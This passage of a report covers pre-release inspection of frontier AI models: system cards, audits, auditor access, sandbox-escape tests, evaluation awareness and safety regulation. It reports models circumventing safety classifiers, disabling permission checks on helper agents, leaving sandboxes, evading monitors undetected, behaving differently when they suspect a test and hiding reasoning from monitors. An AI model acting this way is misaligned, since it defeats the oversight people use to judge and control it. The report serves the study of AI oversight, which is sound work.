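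The cases also give poor estimates of how often such failures occur. AISI's ten runs out of 122 come from a hard and sometimes misconfigured challenge with the usual protections off. Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but the first filter flagged fewer than one transcript in 50 as suspicious, and in most of the others the model probably had no way to reach an outside system. After the Hugging Face breach, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious, according to The Decoder. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. If the logs also recorded how many runs each company had made and under what conditions, outsiders could calculate rates, but only for failures that somebody had noticed.

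## How frontier models are inspected before release

The log that METR called for would record failures after they happen, but AI companies also look for faults in their most capable models, known as frontier models, before releasing them. They publish much of what they find in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, including cyberattacks and the model's own welfare. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

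### What developers test

In the simplest tests, testers give a model harmful requests, exam questions or software with known flaws, and score only its outputs. They sometimes test a version that users won't get. Anthropic, for example, also tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have carried out the request.

In automated audits, an AI auditor holds long conversations with the model in invented situations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a January update that added 70 scenarios to the company's auditing tool and made its conversations more realistic. Anthropic also searches training records for cheating and monitors how the model behaves when Anthropic staff use it. Through this monitoring, it found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, launching helper agents with permission checks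 switched off. Such cases made up fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. Researchers also examine the model's internals, mainly to judge how far they can trust the other results.

OpenAI runs fixed tests, monitors models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

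On a test of how well a model can run covert influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test was no longer hard enough to distinguish strong models from one another and the people being influenced were simulated.

### What outsiders get to see

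Outside bodies usually have much less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of their assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use. When a developer allows more access, it normally signs a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees. It can also strongly influence what the outsiders examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

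Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list the access that different inspectors typically have:

| Inspector | Typical access |
| --- | --- |
| The developer's own teams | White-box |
| Regulators and government agencies | Grey-box or white-box |
| Trusted outside auditors | Grey-box |
| Independent researchers and civil society groups | Black-box |
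| Users | Black-box |

Developers refuse to give inspectors more access because competitors could copy their data and training methods, and thieves could steal the weights or learn how to get around a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential, but argue that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. A few auditors could read the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could summarize material that even those auditors may not see.

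Having auditors read on the premises removes most of the risk of leaks. Summaries are a weaker solution because auditors would have to trust the model that wrote them. METR's investigators had this problem when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of the Hugging Face breach.

The value of deeper access to a model depends on what auditors are checking. Goyal and colleagues found that it often adds little when auditors look for fairness gaps, which a developer could cite as a reason not to grant it. But they also found that auditors could not recognise falsified answers from a model's predictions alone. Deeper access therefore matters a great deal for checking whether a developer is telling the truth, which is part of why the public wants outside auditors.

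Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, would require more private information and cover the whole company as well as its models. The third and fourth levels are not feasible yet. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

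Auditors also have little time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. An auditor who spent two months on Mythos 5.1 after its release would have reported about a week before the company replaced it.

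Even governments may need a developer's consent to test a model before release. The UK's AISI tests leading models before release, but in September Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it would not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident in July. It resumed most testing around the end of September, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By December it had published results on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so at least one of the companies had restored its access. AISI wants to help the industry develop standards rather than impose requirements, according to *Towards technical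 best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

### The assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2

Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's tests of it ranged from simple counts to assessments that required judgment.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in a test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. The score is easy to interpret because the testers knew every answer in advance, although a model may have read about some of the flaws during training.

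The biology results needed much more interpretation. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of a trial in which people used the model for research in two scenarios. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was.

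Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but objected that Anthropic hadn't made clear what score would have crossed it. Without such a score, a model could become dangerous through a series of modest improvements without any single result forcing a decision.

Anthropic also tested whether the model would stay within a sandbox that the company had deliberately weakened. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, the model that had attacked a real software project in AISI's test. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to mean much.

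AISI researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without being detected, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models stayed below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16% of all its runs in the weakest one (0.36 × 0.45) ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

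The two results are compatible. Anthropic measured how often the model leaves a sandbox without being asked, and AISI measured how often it avoids detection when told to leave. A developer needs both figures, because a low rate of attempts is less reassuring if most attempts would go unnoticed.

Anthropic rated the risk of dangerous behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes settings as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. The company had rated the risk for earlier models as "very low", but changed the rating to "low" in August because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

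### When a model suspects a test

The 3.1% is good evidence about ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. In one of the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. Anthropic had also noticed that the model voiced such suspicions more often than the company's other recent models, and said this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

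Test results are weaker evidence if a model behaves well whenever it identifies a probable test. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without misbehaving. By the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of runs, a tester could normally say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if the model identified 960 of those runs as probable tests and always behaves well in such runs, only the other 40 are evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises to 3/40, or 7.5%. More tests of the same kind would lower the bound very slowly, since only one run in 25 would count.

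This is the worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, and one that is sure it is being tested may still behave as usual. Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask it to behave as usual in tests. However, some of the 40 runs may not count either, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes did this.

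One of the main reasons developers look inside a model before release is to check whether it is aware of being tested. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant the internal readings showed no awareness of a test. Scores from 2 to 5 meant the signs of awareness were weak or unconnected to anything the model did, and scores of 6 or more meant the readings linked the awareness to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

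Anthropic's 43% and AISI's 96% are compatible because they measure different things in different scenarios. AISI counted runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic counted transcripts in which that awareness seemed to affect a choice.

cheema's main complaint is that the system card offers almost no estimate of what the awareness changed. A model might refuse to leak a document that it would have leaked in real use, or it might only add a remark that the scenario looks artificial. Both could score 6 or more, but only the first would make the model look safer than it is.

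Researchers could use steering to measure how a model's internal representation of being tested affects its behavior. They would suppress that representation, repeat the same scenarios and see whether the model misbehaves more often. If the rate of misbehavior rose from 3% to 10%, and suppressing random directions in its activations left the rate at 3%, the original test had probably made the model look too safe. If the rate stayed at 3%, the representation would matter less, provided the researchers had suppressed it. That is hard to confirm because nobody has an independent record of whether the model still represented the scenarios as tests.

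Developers also try to make tests harder for models to recognise. The changes in *Petri 2.0* were partly intended to do this. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data or implausible responses from simulated tools can reveal that a scenario is a test. Realistic tests are useful even when the internal readings are unreliable, but developers have to keep improving them as models get better at noticing details.

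The model's written reasoning, which is the easiest evidence of its suspicions to obtain, is also becoming less informative. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models that AISI had tested before was about six minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once told that a monitor was watching. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by AISI researchers (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Inspectors will therefore probably depend more on the models' internals, which most outsiders can't see.

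### Safety cases and outside reviews

A developer can turn these results into a decision by writing a safety case, an argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. OpenAI introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. The first review could matter more, because a model that stays inside the company, like the research model in the Hugging Face breach, never reaches the second.

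Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses a similar kind of argument, built from eight numbered claims. One claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, and still unknown to the company, is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it with four weaker arguments:

1. Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
2. Experiments with deliberately bad training make it somewhat unlikely.
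3. The training that these particular models went through makes it somewhat unlikely.
4. The results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, or odds of 1 to 4. If each of four arguments rests on evidence three times as likely for a sound model as for a misaligned one, together they reduce the odds by a factor of 81, to 1 to 324, or a chance of about 0.3%. But the first and last arguments could fail together if earlier models and the current one all recognised their tests. Without those two, the odds fall only by a factor of 9, and the chance is about 2.7%. Anthropic lists as one limit of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

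Outside reviewers can test such an argument against evidence that the public doesn't have. METR did this in November for another of Anthropic's thresholds, which concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 had reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. METR examined internal data and estimated that AI was speeding up the research by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3, according to Mowshowitz. It also said that the August risk report had understated the acceleration.

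Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up too. That may be a good reason, but the redactions prevent readers from checking how METR got from the data to its figure of 1.9. They have to trust METR's judgment, which is still better than having only Anthropic's.

The system card for Mythos 5.2 didn't treat Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress as crossed, and Mowshowitz objected strongly to this. On 10 November, the day after the model's release, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The tests and METR's estimate couldn't settle the question alone, because the company also had to decide how much weight to give a forecast.

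Records that a company publishes about itself are useful even when nobody can verify them fully. In a system card, the company makes specific, dated statements that later evidence can contradict, as METR's evidence did. Readers can also compare the company's models on the same test, as with the fall from 39% to 3.1%. But they can't tell from a card which tests the company ran but left out, or whether it softened a bad result. An honest record can also be incomplete, like the first list of security incidents that Anthropic published.

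### Duties in law and voluntary accords

The law requires developers to inspect their models and publish some of the results, but mostly lets them choose the inspectors. Anthropic's September system card lists two sets of rules it must meet, California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| Rules | Force | What developers have to do | Role of outside inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
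| SB 53 (California) | Law | Publish a safety framework, and summarise risk assessments when releasing a new frontier model | Large developers must state how far outsiders took part, but need not involve any |
| AI Act (EU) | Law | Test the most powerful general-purpose models and reduce serious risks | The developer may do the testing itself |
| Code of Practice (EU) | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | Follow a more detailed process for assessing and reducing those risks | Normally expected, with exceptions |
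| White House Accord (US) | Voluntary | Form internal safety teams | Companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. These summaries could cover a research model that is never released to the public. The EU AI Act's testing duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

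Before September 2026, the US government had set up a voluntary framework for companies to share frontier models with it before release, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump that month, adds outside auditors. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to an end-of-month deadline for external auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.
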